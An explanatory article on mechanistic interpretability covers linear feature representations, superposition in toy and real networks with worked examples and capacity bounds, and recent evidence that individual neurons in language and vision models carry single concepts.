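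The number of possible answers also matters. A map that chooses among a few continents can do well even if the continent isn't salient, whereas the correct CEO or father is different in nearly every example. The number of answers can't be the whole explanation, because capitals are all different too.

Some of the measured linearity is an artefact of scoring only the first token of an answer. When asked which university a person attended, the model began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a linear map could match that token without identifying the institution. Predictions of presidents' birth and election years initially got a perfect score because both the map and the model were predicting a space. After a correction, the scores were 0.74 for birth years and 0.79 for election years.

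Rohweder and colleagues also tested the components of the maps separately, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model gave all 22 capitals correctly, but the map for capitals reproduced only 12. Combining *W* from the map for largest cities with *b* from the map for capitals also produced 12 capitals, while *b* alone produced none. Much of what distinguishes "capital" from "largest city" is therefore in the constant *b*, while *W* carries information about the country that serves both relations. This undermines the natural assumption that each linear relation has its own matrix.

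A low score doesn't prove that a relation is nonlinear, because the method can miss linear structure. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict a model's answers to questions about a sentence, using only the model's activation for the sentence without the question. On held-out sentences, the probe predicted the answers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B about tense and truthfulness with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 0.9 or higher. The slope-based maps came close to the probe's score only for truthfulness. However, these questions had two to 20 possible answers, so the results don't show that a better probe would find a linear map from companies to CEOs.

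### Why would features be linear?

One proposed reason is that linear features take little computation to read. Every attention head and neuron starts by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so it can read a feature that has its own direction in a single step. A feature like *m* × *t* would need extra computation first. The Othello results fit this explanation, but Lee and colleagues rightly call it largely speculative. It is also hard to refute. For example, GPT-J finds CEOs without a linear map from the company's activation, but it may do so in several steps, each of which reads a linear feature.

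Another candidate is normalisation, the rescaling step before each layer. If a layer divides every activation by its length, then (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), and the layer can't use the difference in length. This favours storing information in the direction of the whole activation. It doesn't favour lines over curves, however, since the points on a ring can all have the same length. Normalisation is also nonlinear, and Hernandez and colleagues treat it as a limitation of their linear approximation.

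The most developed explanation concerns the training objective. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, analysed a simplified model in which every token is a combination of two-valued concepts, such as royal or not and male or female. As in Park and colleagues' theory, the log odds of "queen" over "king" are *λ*·(*γ*(queen) − *γ*(king)), where *λ* is the final activation for the context. Suppose that in every context that leaves gender open, these log odds equal those of "woman" over "man". Then

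*λ*·[(*γ*(queen) − *γ*(king)) − (*γ*(woman) − *γ*(man))] = 0

for all these contexts. The two differences must therefore be identical, except in directions that none of the contexts use.

Real text doesn't meet this condition, because the ratio of women to men differs between texts about monarchs and texts about pedestrians. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an argument about gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. After "She is the", the probabilities of "king" and "man" should be close to zero, which requires very large dot products. Training keeps pushing both differences, "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", towards the direction that best separates female contexts from male ones, so they end up parallel. The proof covers a simplified part of the training problem.

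In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. In LLaMA-2-7B, the difference between French and Spanish contexts aligned better with the matching word differences than with others, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

This explains well why pairs of words line up at the output, but not why the relation between countries and their capitals is linear while the one between companies and their CEOs is not. It also assumes that every concept has two values, so it doesn't predict what shape the seven weekdays form. Finally, the simplified model has no layers, and training can move each context's vector freely.

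### The wrong layer

The theory therefore can't explain why linear structure is usually clearest in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, in which probes and steering worked best at layer 15 of 28. Valer and colleagues found that probes for language and tense already did well in early layers, while those for truthfulness did best in the middle layers.

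An experiment by Hernandez and colleagues offers a partial explanation. For the sport that a person plays, the map from GPT-J's activations was faithful from layer 7 to layer 17 and then quickly got worse. When the researchers removed the words "plays the sport of" from the prompts, so that the sport came directly after the name, faithfulness kept improving in the later layers. This suggests that late layers replace general information about the person with whatever helps to predict the next word, which is "plays" in the original prompts and a sport such as "basketball" in the shortened ones.

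That would explain why linear structure fades, and why it might remain at the last layer for features of the next token. It doesn't explain why the middle layers are linear, which remains an open problem. The fading also isn't universal, since the Othello probes stayed 99.5% accurate through the last layer.

### A code that uses size instead of direction

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a counterexample that holds however many dimensions a linear feature may have, unlike the weekday ring. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and repeat them. A GRU is an older type of network that reads one token at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single vector.

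The obvious linear solution is to give each position in the sequence its own subspace. The smallest networks instead stored the tokens at different scales in the same space. A GRU updates its memory with the rule

new memory = (1 − *z*) × old memory + *z* × new content,

where *z* is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, called a gate. In the small networks, the gates closed gradually and together as the sequence went on, so each token went into memory at a smaller scale than the one before.

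Decimal digits work in a similar way. One can store the digits 7, 3 and 5 as 7 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 7.35. All three lie on one axis, so no direction isolates the 3. To read it, one has to identify the 7 and subtract it first. Changing the 3 to an 8 is easier, because one only has to add 0.1 × (8 − 3) = 0.5, which gives 7.85.

Csordás and colleagues did the equivalent in their intervention. To replace token A with token B at some position, they added the difference between the learned vectors for B and A, multiplied by a learned scale for that position. They compared this with finding the best subspace for each position, or for each pair of neighbouring tokens, and swapping it between the memories of two sequences. The table shows how often the network then repeated the intended sequence.

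| Size of memory vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace per token pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scaled difference | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The same search succeeded on equally small networks that didn't receive their own previous output as input, which makes it less likely that the failure at sizes 48 and 64 was a failure of the search. The scaled differences also worked in large networks that had linear subspaces, so their success alone wouldn't refute linearity. The evidence against linearity is that the scaled differences worked in the small networks where the search failed.

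This refutes the strong version of the hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks. It also weakens the argument that networks learn linear directions because weighted sums can easily read them. GRUs take weighted sums of their memory too, but they still learned a code that such sums can't separate.

The finding may not carry over to transformers, for three reasons. A GRU must store the whole sequence in one vector, whereas a transformer keeps activations for every position and can access them through attention. The GRU's encoding also relied on gates that shrink each new token, which a standard transformer doesn't have. GRUs with wider hidden states tended to use separate subspaces instead, and transformers have much wider activations, although they also have far more to store.

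Normalisation, however, wouldn't prevent such a code, because dividing 7 + 0.3 + 0.05 by any number leaves the ratios between the three parts unchanged. Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly with structured state-space models in mind. These newer networks also carry a memory from token to token, and the finding may be more relevant to them.

### What a successful probe shows

A linear probe that works on new data shows that a later layer could extract the same information in one step, but the model may still not use it. Hernandez and colleagues found that GPT-J often repeated a falsehood while the truth was readable from its activations. Their prompts stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then began the sentence a third time. The model gave the true answer only 2% of the time. When the researchers applied the linear map for the relation (here, from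 country to capital) to the activation at the last mention of the subject ("England"), the true answer ranked first in 54% of cases.

A probe's success also depends on what the labels measure. Llama-3.1-8B was bad at judging whether sentences were subjective, with an F1 score of 0.63, slightly below the 0.64 from always choosing the most common label. Valer and colleagues' probe still predicted the model's answers with a score of 0.88. The probe had found a linear representation of the model's answer, which was often wrong.

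A good probe does not guarantee a good steering vector. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concluded that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly.

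## How superposition stores more features than dimensions

Experiments on linear directions usually test for one feature at a time. Superposition raises the question of how many features can share a space and still be readable.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of superposition with two conditions. Each feature's direction must have a nonzero dot product with at least one other feature's direction. A single decoder, a rule for turning activations back into feature values, must also be able to recover every feature to within a chosen average error. Even a handful of features in a large space can meet these conditions. The stronger claim that matters for language models is that the number of recoverable features exceeds the number of dimensions.

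### Three things that resemble superposition

Directions can overlap without superposition in this stronger sense. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.5, 0.87), which are 60 degrees apart. The probe (1, −0.58) reads "cat" perfectly because its dot product with the "happy" direction is zero, and the probe (0, 1.15) reads "happy" perfectly for the same reason. Any two features in two dimensions have such probes unless their directions lie on the same line. If a third feature is added, the three can't all have perfect linear probes.

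Neurons can be polysemantic even when feature directions don't overlap. Suppose two features in a layer of two neurons have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are orthogonal, and rotating the space by 45 degrees would give each feature its own neuron. Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which the layer had enough neurons for every feature to have its own. The random starting weights favoured the same neuron for several features, and training did not separate them.

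In a distributed code, a concept is a pattern across several neurons instead of a single dedicated one. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) mentions a neuron in the human brain that became known for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston but also responded to her co-star Lisa Kudrow. The rotated pair of features above forms a distributed code without superposition. Superposition can also occur without a distributed code, as when a single neuron stores one feature as a positive value and another as a negative value.

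### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to find out when superposition arises. Its input is a list *x* of *m* feature values. Each value is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *h* = *Wx*, which has only *d* entries, and then tries to reconstruct the original:

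*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a list of learned constants. The columns of *W* are the feature directions *w*₁, …, *w*ₘ. Before the ReLU, the output for feature *i* is

*xᵢ*|*wᵢ*|² + (sum over all other features *j* of *xⱼ* *wᵢ*·*wⱼ*) + *bᵢ*.

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from other active features. Training minimises the average of the sum of *Iᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*)², where *Iᵢ* is the importance the researchers assign to feature *i*.

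When features were often active, the trained networks gave the most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. As features became sparser, meaning active less often, the networks kept more of them and had them share dimensions. The directions representing these features often formed regular shapes, such as opposite pairs on a line, triangles and pentagons in a plane, and tetrahedra in three dimensions.

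The case of two features in one dimension shows why sparsity matters. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. A network that stores one feature and always outputs 0 for the other has an average squared error of *p*. A network that shares the dimension can use the directions +1 and −1, so that *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and output ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). These outputs are correct unless both features are active, which happens with probability *p*². The features then cancel and the network outputs 0 for both, so its average squared error is 2*p*².

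| Probability of being active | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error with a dedicated dimension | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Error with a shared dimension | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The ReLU is essential. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear decoder for the shared dimension explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. When *x*₁ is active, *h* is 1, and a linear decoder can't use that value to estimate the first feature without also changing its estimate of the second.

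*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves a more general result for a close variant of the model. The variant has no constants *b* and raises each output to an odd power instead of applying a ReLU. The result concerns how much the best network reduces the error compared with always answering zero. Without superposition, the reduction is proportional to *pd*, and a linear decoder can't do better even with superposition. When outputs are cubed, inputs are very sparse and there are more than *d*³ features, superposition increases the reduction to the order of *pd*³.

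### Three features in a plane

The triangle shows both what superposition achieves and how it fails. Take three directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees:

*w*₁ = (1, 0), *w*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), *w*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two is −0.5. Let *b* be zero.

| Input *x* | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
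| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because all the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it. When two features are equally active, the network recovers each at half strength, because each subtracts 0.5 from the other. If one is much weaker than the other, the network outputs zero for the weaker one.

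The last two failures have different causes. The weaker feature disappears because the decoder is too simple. With at most two active features, every activation corresponds to only one input, so a more complicated decoder could recover both values. When all three features are equally active, however, their directions add up to zero. The activation is then the same as when no features are active, and no decoder can tell the two inputs apart.

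Interference can also be positive. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, so a feature with value 1 causes a false reading of 0.31 for each of its neighbours. Setting every *bᵢ* to −0.31 removes these false readings but also lowers the active feature's own reading from 1 to 0.69. The network can compensate by making all directions longer and scaling *b* to match.

### Nearly orthogonal directions

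In high dimensions, directions can overlap much less. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a standard proof, using random vectors, that *d* dimensions have room for at least about exp(*dμ*²/4) directions whose pairwise cosines are all smaller than *μ* in absolute value. For *d* = 4,096, that is about 28,000 directions with cosines below 0.1, or about 6 × 10¹⁷ with cosines below 0.2.

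We can't tell from these numbers how many features a model can use, because interference adds up when several features are active. Suppose a million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, and 50 of them are active with a value of 1. The cosine between two directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/64. The 50 contributions to the reading of an inactive feature have random signs and partly cancel, so a typical false reading is √50/64, or about 0.11. The largest false reading among the million features will be slightly above 0.5.

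Suppose an adversary picks an inactive feature and activates the 50 others that overlap most with it in the positive direction. Their cosines with it average about 0.065, so the false reading is about 3.2, more than three times the reading of a feature that is present. The number of features that fit therefore depends heavily on whether a model must handle every combination of active features or only typical ones.

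### Reading every combination

Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims that people often treat as equivalent. Linear representation means that the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each feature's value from that sum. Their main result is about how many dimensions *d* a layer needs for *m* features if at most *k* are active, each with a value between −1 and 1, and the error must stay below *ε* for every allowed combination of feature values.

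If any decoder is allowed, on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough. This result comes from compressed sensing, which studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. Among all lists of feature values that would produce the activation, one suitable decoder picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values. This is an optimisation problem that a neuron can't solve with one weighted sum.

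For linear probes, on the order of *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough. The proof uses random directions with pairwise cosines below *ε*/*k*. Even if the interference from all *k* active features adds up, the total stays below *ε*.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no linear scheme can do much better, because any such scheme needs at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) dimensions. Their proof has four steps.

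1. Make a table of how strongly each feature's probe responds to each feature. Perfect probes would give ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, but this table would have rank *m*, whereas *d* dimensions allow a rank of at most *d*.
2. By a theorem of Noga Alon, even a table that is only close to perfect needs a high rank. If *d* is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than *ε*/*k*.
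3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of linked points, then implies that there are very many such pairs. At least one probe must respond this strongly to 2*k* other features.
4. At least *k* of those responses have the same sign. Activating these *k* features together produces an error above *ε*.

The proof constrains the dot products between probes and feature directions, but not those between the feature directions themselves. Garg and colleagues construct an example in which all feature directions point almost the same way and linear probes still work. So superposition doesn't require small cosines between feature directions, though they are a convenient way to achieve it.

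A version of the lower bound also covers features that are either present or absent, where the probe only has to score above a threshold when the feature is present. Adding a constant and a ReLU to the probe doesn't help, because neither can reverse the order of two activations' readings. The ReLU still helps in the toy model, where it lowers the average error by removing small false readings.

### Reading typical combinations

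Requiring success on every combination may be too strict, since most sets of 50 features never occur together in real text. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, relaxes the requirement. One first fixes the set of active features and then draws all feature directions at random. Without noise, every reading has an error below *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ* if

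*d* ≥ (2*k*/*ε*²) ln(2*m*/*δ*).

The number of dimensions now grows with *k* instead of *k*², because random contributions partly cancel and their sum typically grows only with √*k*.

The table compares the results for *k* = 50 and *m* = 1,000,000. The middle column uses natural logarithms and leaves out the constants, so its values are not estimates of the required dimensions. The last column includes the constants where the proofs give them, assuming *ε* = 0.5 and, in the last row, a 1% chance of failure.

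| Guarantee | Formula without constants | Dimensions with constants |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear decoder, every combination: enough | *k* log(*m*/*k*) ≈ 500 | not given |
| Linear probes, every combination: necessary | (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) ≈ 6,300 | not given |
| Linear probes, every combination: enough | *k*² log *m* ≈ 35,000 | about 550,000 |
| Linear probes, a given combination: enough | *k* log *m* ≈ 690 | about 7,600 |

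The constants matter a great deal. With a million dimensions, every feature could have its own, so the worst-case construction saves less than half of them. The lower bound is no more precise, since it leaves open whether 6,300 dimensions would be too few or far more than necessary. Vompa's formula is more encouraging. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, it guarantees accurate readings with up to 26 of a million features active, again with a 1% chance of failure.

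Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same gap for the toy model's own decoder, using features that are either 0 or 1. With suitable directions, the decoder can identify the active features with high probability when up to the order of *d*/log *m* features are active at random. If it has to work for every combination of active features, the limit is on the order of √*d*. For 50 evenly spread directions in 25 dimensions, their theorem puts this second limit at exactly three active features, though some larger sets still work, including a set of six in one example.

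The difficulty in all of these cases is reading the features with simple operations, not storing enough information. Specifying which 50 of a million features are active takes about 780 bits, or less than a fifth of a bit for each of 4,096 dimensions.

Vompa acknowledges that the connection to language models is speculative. The directions learned in training aren't random, and the features in a text aren't independent of those directions. All of these results also assume the decoder is given the directions. Finding them in a trained model is a separate problem, which sparse autoencoders are designed to solve.

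### Storing and computing

A layer also has to compute new features, such as "the text is in French and asks a question", from the ones it receives, which takes more resources than storing them. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit for networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of such "and" combinations. With a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, a network of width *n* can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* combinations. Doubling the width therefore roughly quadruples this limit, whereas it squares the number of features the network can store at a fixed *k*.

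Hänni and colleagues showed in 2024 how the same neurons can detect many different pairs of active features. In their construction, each neuron receives a random selection of the input features, adds them up, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. If the features are either 0 or 1, the neuron fires only when at least two of its inputs are active. The average output of all neurons that receive both feature A and feature B then indicates whether both are active. Some of these neurons also fire for other pairs, but when few features are active, this has little effect on the average.

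According to the same work, suitable random networks already make every such combination linearly readable. A successful probe for "French and a question" therefore doesn't show that the model learned to compute that combination.

It is also unclear how readily training finds such solutions. Dan Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Its error was lower than if it had handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the other 50, which suggested that it computed in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the target outputs slightly mixed the features, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

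Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the unmixed task. With squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more than many small ones, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. This is good evidence that small networks can learn to compute in superposition, and that whether they do can depend on the loss function.

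### Measuring superposition with entropy

In a real network, nobody knows the true features, so one can't simply count them. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose an estimate based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations and calculate each dictionary entry's share *pᵢ* of the total activation across many inputs. The effective number of features is

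*F* = exp(−sum of *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*),

and dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. Four entries with equal shares give *F* = 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give *F* = 2.6. In a layer with two neurons, the results would be 2 and 1.3, and anything above 1 counts as superposition.

The researchers tested the measure on 100 toy models that stored 20 features in five neurons. Estimates from sparse autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with values computed directly from the models' weights. On another task, the estimate levelled off as the dictionary grew only if the autoencoder had a strong enough penalty on activity, and kept rising if the penalty was weak.

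Unlike the usual definition, the measure gives little weight to rare features, even though superposition should store these most easily. Bereska and colleagues give the example of a network with 1,000 interpretable features but only 50 effective ones. If that network had 100 neurons, the measure would indicate no superposition, even though the network would have ten times as many features as neurons. The researchers recommend using the measure to compare networks, not to count features.

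Superposition might make networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that cause a network to make mistakes. An attacker can slightly activate many features that all interfere with the same reading. In the toy model, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. This suggests that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, should reduce superposition.

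Bereska and colleagues tested this on image classifiers. Adversarial training increased the effective number of features by up to 100% with two classes, but often reduced it, by up to 60%, with ten. Single-layer networks with eight hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper image network, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, and late layers gained up to four times as many.

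These results contradict the prediction that robust networks always have less superposition. They don't show that interference is harmless, because a network could add features and still arrange them in a way that makes attacks less effective. Stevinson and colleagues provide more direct evidence from attacks on small classifiers trained on artificial data. Once the classifiers had as many dimensions as classes, the directions became orthogonal, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

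### Sparsity, linearity and independence

Superposition depends mostly on sparsity. In a simplified version of the toy model with independent features, Scherlis and colleagues (2022) showed that sharing dimensions can help only if the features' kurtosis, a measure of how much they consist of rare large values, is above 3. A feature that is usually 0 and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1 meets this condition if it is active less than a third of the time. Bereska and colleagues saw what may be the same limit in networks that reverse or sort short sequences, where most features are probably needed for every input. As they compressed these networks, the effective number of features per dimension rose to about 1. Further compression made performance collapse instead of producing superposition.

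The theory also assumes that features are linear, so each combination of active features has its own flat subspace, and the activations lie on a union of these subspaces. The capacity bounds don't cover features that follow a curve or codes that rely on scale, such as the one the small GRUs use.

The worst-case bounds don't require features to be independent, since they cover every combination, but the toy model's advantage depends on how often features occur together. Two independent features that are each active 1% of the time occur together in one input in 10,000. If they always occur together, they do so in one input in 100, and giving them opposite directions would make the network miss both every time. Features that never occur together can have opposite directions without any interference.

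Overlap can even help when features are correlated. "Christmas" and "December" often appear in the same text, so if their directions are similar, each strengthens the signal for the other. But in an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July", the model may wrongly detect "December" as well. Prieto and colleagues (2026) trained toy models on correlated features and found that the directions formed clusters and circles similar to those in language models. A ring of months in a plot is therefore compatible with a superposition of one-dimensional features.

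## Whether single neurons carry single concepts

Researchers came to believe in superposition partly because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A layer with more features than neurons would have to contain such polysemantic neurons. In 2026, researchers at three organisations reported that neurons in current language models are much easier to understand than earlier work had suggested. If they are right, one of the original reasons for believing in superposition no longer holds. Superposition could still occur in the residual stream, because even a neuron with a single function has to write its output there, along with hundreds of thousands of others.

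### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation, that the neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it". In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described a circuit in the same network where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in a later layer. That circuit became the standard example of superposition in a real network.

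Language models also have neurons that respond to more than one concept. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists much of the evidence, including a 2020 study in which neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes on the Pythia models. A sparse probe is a linear probe limited to a few neurons, so it can test whether detecting a concept takes one neuron or several. Many neurons were polysemantic, but small combinations of them recovered concepts cleanly.

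The strongest evidence against single neurons carrying single concepts came from two results from the same year. At OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, and the explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7%. At Anthropic, a rater scored how interpretable neurons in a one-layer model were on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

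A low score may mean that the neuron doesn't carry a single concept, or that the explanation is bad. One commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. The direction's activation rises when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the direction is polysemantic.

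### Sparse circuits

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues asked in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* how many neurons a model needs for a simple task. Llama-3.1-8B had to continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits. They called the top-ranked neurons the circuit and tested it by replacing other neurons' activations with their averages.

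They used two scores, faithfulness and completeness. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the full model and 0 when every neuron is set to its average. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives 0.2, the completeness score is 0.2/4 = 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0. The completeness score is necessary because a circuit could be sufficient for the task while other neurons perform the same computation in parallel.

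About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both scores, averaged over four versions of the task. They matched sparse autoencoders whose dictionaries had eight directions per dimension of the residual stream, although the model has only 3.5 neurons per dimension in each layer.

Two changes of method explain why earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders. Earlier researchers used the output of the MLP block, a vector whose coordinates have no special meaning, instead of the neurons' activations. This alone made circuits about 100 times larger. They also estimated each neuron's effect by averaging slopes at several points between the two sentences, which is noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead computed the slope once, in a copy of the model with its nonlinear parts frozen, but ran the final tests on the original model.

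These results compare neurons with other units on equal terms, but they don't show that each neuron has one meaning. A neuron that helps to choose between "is" and "are" could also respond to recipes, and the test would not detect this. The second experiment addresses the question more directly. It uses prompts that require two steps, such as finding the state a city is in and then that state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

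### One main job per pole

The boldest claim is in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, Goodfire, October 2026), which estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B do a single main job, often alongside minor variations on it. About 7% do two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

A neuron's activation has two poles, positive and negative. In a gated MLP, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the results. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron can add its output vector *w* to the residual stream or subtract it. If a neuron activates positively on ships and negatively on tax law, each pole carries a single concept, but the neuron as a whole would be counted as polysemantic.

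The estimate also depends on whether one includes weaker activations. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* whose weaker activations include other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. Whether this is one job or several is partly subjective, as is whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. In small samples limited to strong activations, Cammarata estimated that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. He calls the audits preliminary and advises against reading much into any single score.

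The rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much cleaner models have become, because the two figures come from different models and different explainers. The older figure also required a short text to predict a neuron's activation in general, while the newer one is a judgement about whether a pole has one main function.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to a process he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron expands what it detects step by step during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the combination was arbitrary. Recursive generalisation should leave a chain of related cases between the features that share a neuron. Under superposition, where a network packs features together because they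 rarely interfere, those features should usually be unrelated.

### Rereading the classic examples

Cammarata also withdrew the two vision examples that he had helped to make famous. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on his essay, describes his new interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. The neuron responds to foxes' pointed faces, flames and the jets from fireboats, and round things push its activation in the opposite direction.

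The mistake came from feature visualisation, a method that generates an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training images contain many cats and dogs, so the generated images included whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's function. Cammarata's team adjusted the method to match more closely how real photographs activate the neuron, and also examined what suppresses the neuron.

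The V-shape explanation accounts for the neuron's response to flames and jets of water, while the old explanation, cats and cars, does not. But a broad description can fit many images by luck, so the better test is whether it also predicts which V shapes the neuron doesn't respond to.

The "dog neurons" in the second example turned out to detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as many dogs and cars do in photographs. Signals about cars pass through these neurons and then reach separate circuits for cars and dogs. Cammarata had assumed that later neurons recovered the hidden car feature from the particular combination of dog neurons, but he found none that did. He also knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

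A retraining experiment supports the idea that the architecture was at fault. When Cammarata applied newer architectural improvements to InceptionV1, without changing its size or training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost zero to 99–100%. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable, though the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars instead of several for different kinds.

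In another test, Cammarata reduced one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If networks combine unrelated features in single neurons when they have too few neurons, this layer should have contained many such mixtures. All ten neurons were reportedly clear. One handled curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles.

The experiment is less decisive than it looks, because it may have tested a layer where the theory predicts little superposition. In the toy model, superposition arises only among features that are rarely active, and curves are common in photographs. Compressing a layer that detects rare objects would be a harder test.

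There is also contrary evidence from AlexNet, an image network even older than InceptionV1. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares AlexNet's neurons with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. The principal components gave more complete explanations that were also easier to understand. This fits Cammarata's view that early architectures were unusually messy, but it shows that not all neural networks have legible neurons.

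### How much the weak activations matter

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero at each step raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss measures how little probability a model gives to the correct next token. If the loss started at 2, a 2.9% increase would reduce the typical probability of the correct token from 13.5% to 12.8%.

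This shows that a neuron's strong activations account for most of its effect, so an explanation that covers only those may be enough. It is weak evidence against superposition, because superposition also produces sparse activity. In the small network that learned to compute in superposition, each feature used 5 to 7 neurons. If 50 features were active in a layer built that way, they would use at most 350 neurons. One could zero the layer's thousands of other neurons, even though every neuron served several features.

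The second measurement is a more direct test of how many functions a neuron has. For each strong activation, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used the result. They then grouped activations with similar causes and effects into modes, using random directions as baselines. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One exception is a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for "Tornado".

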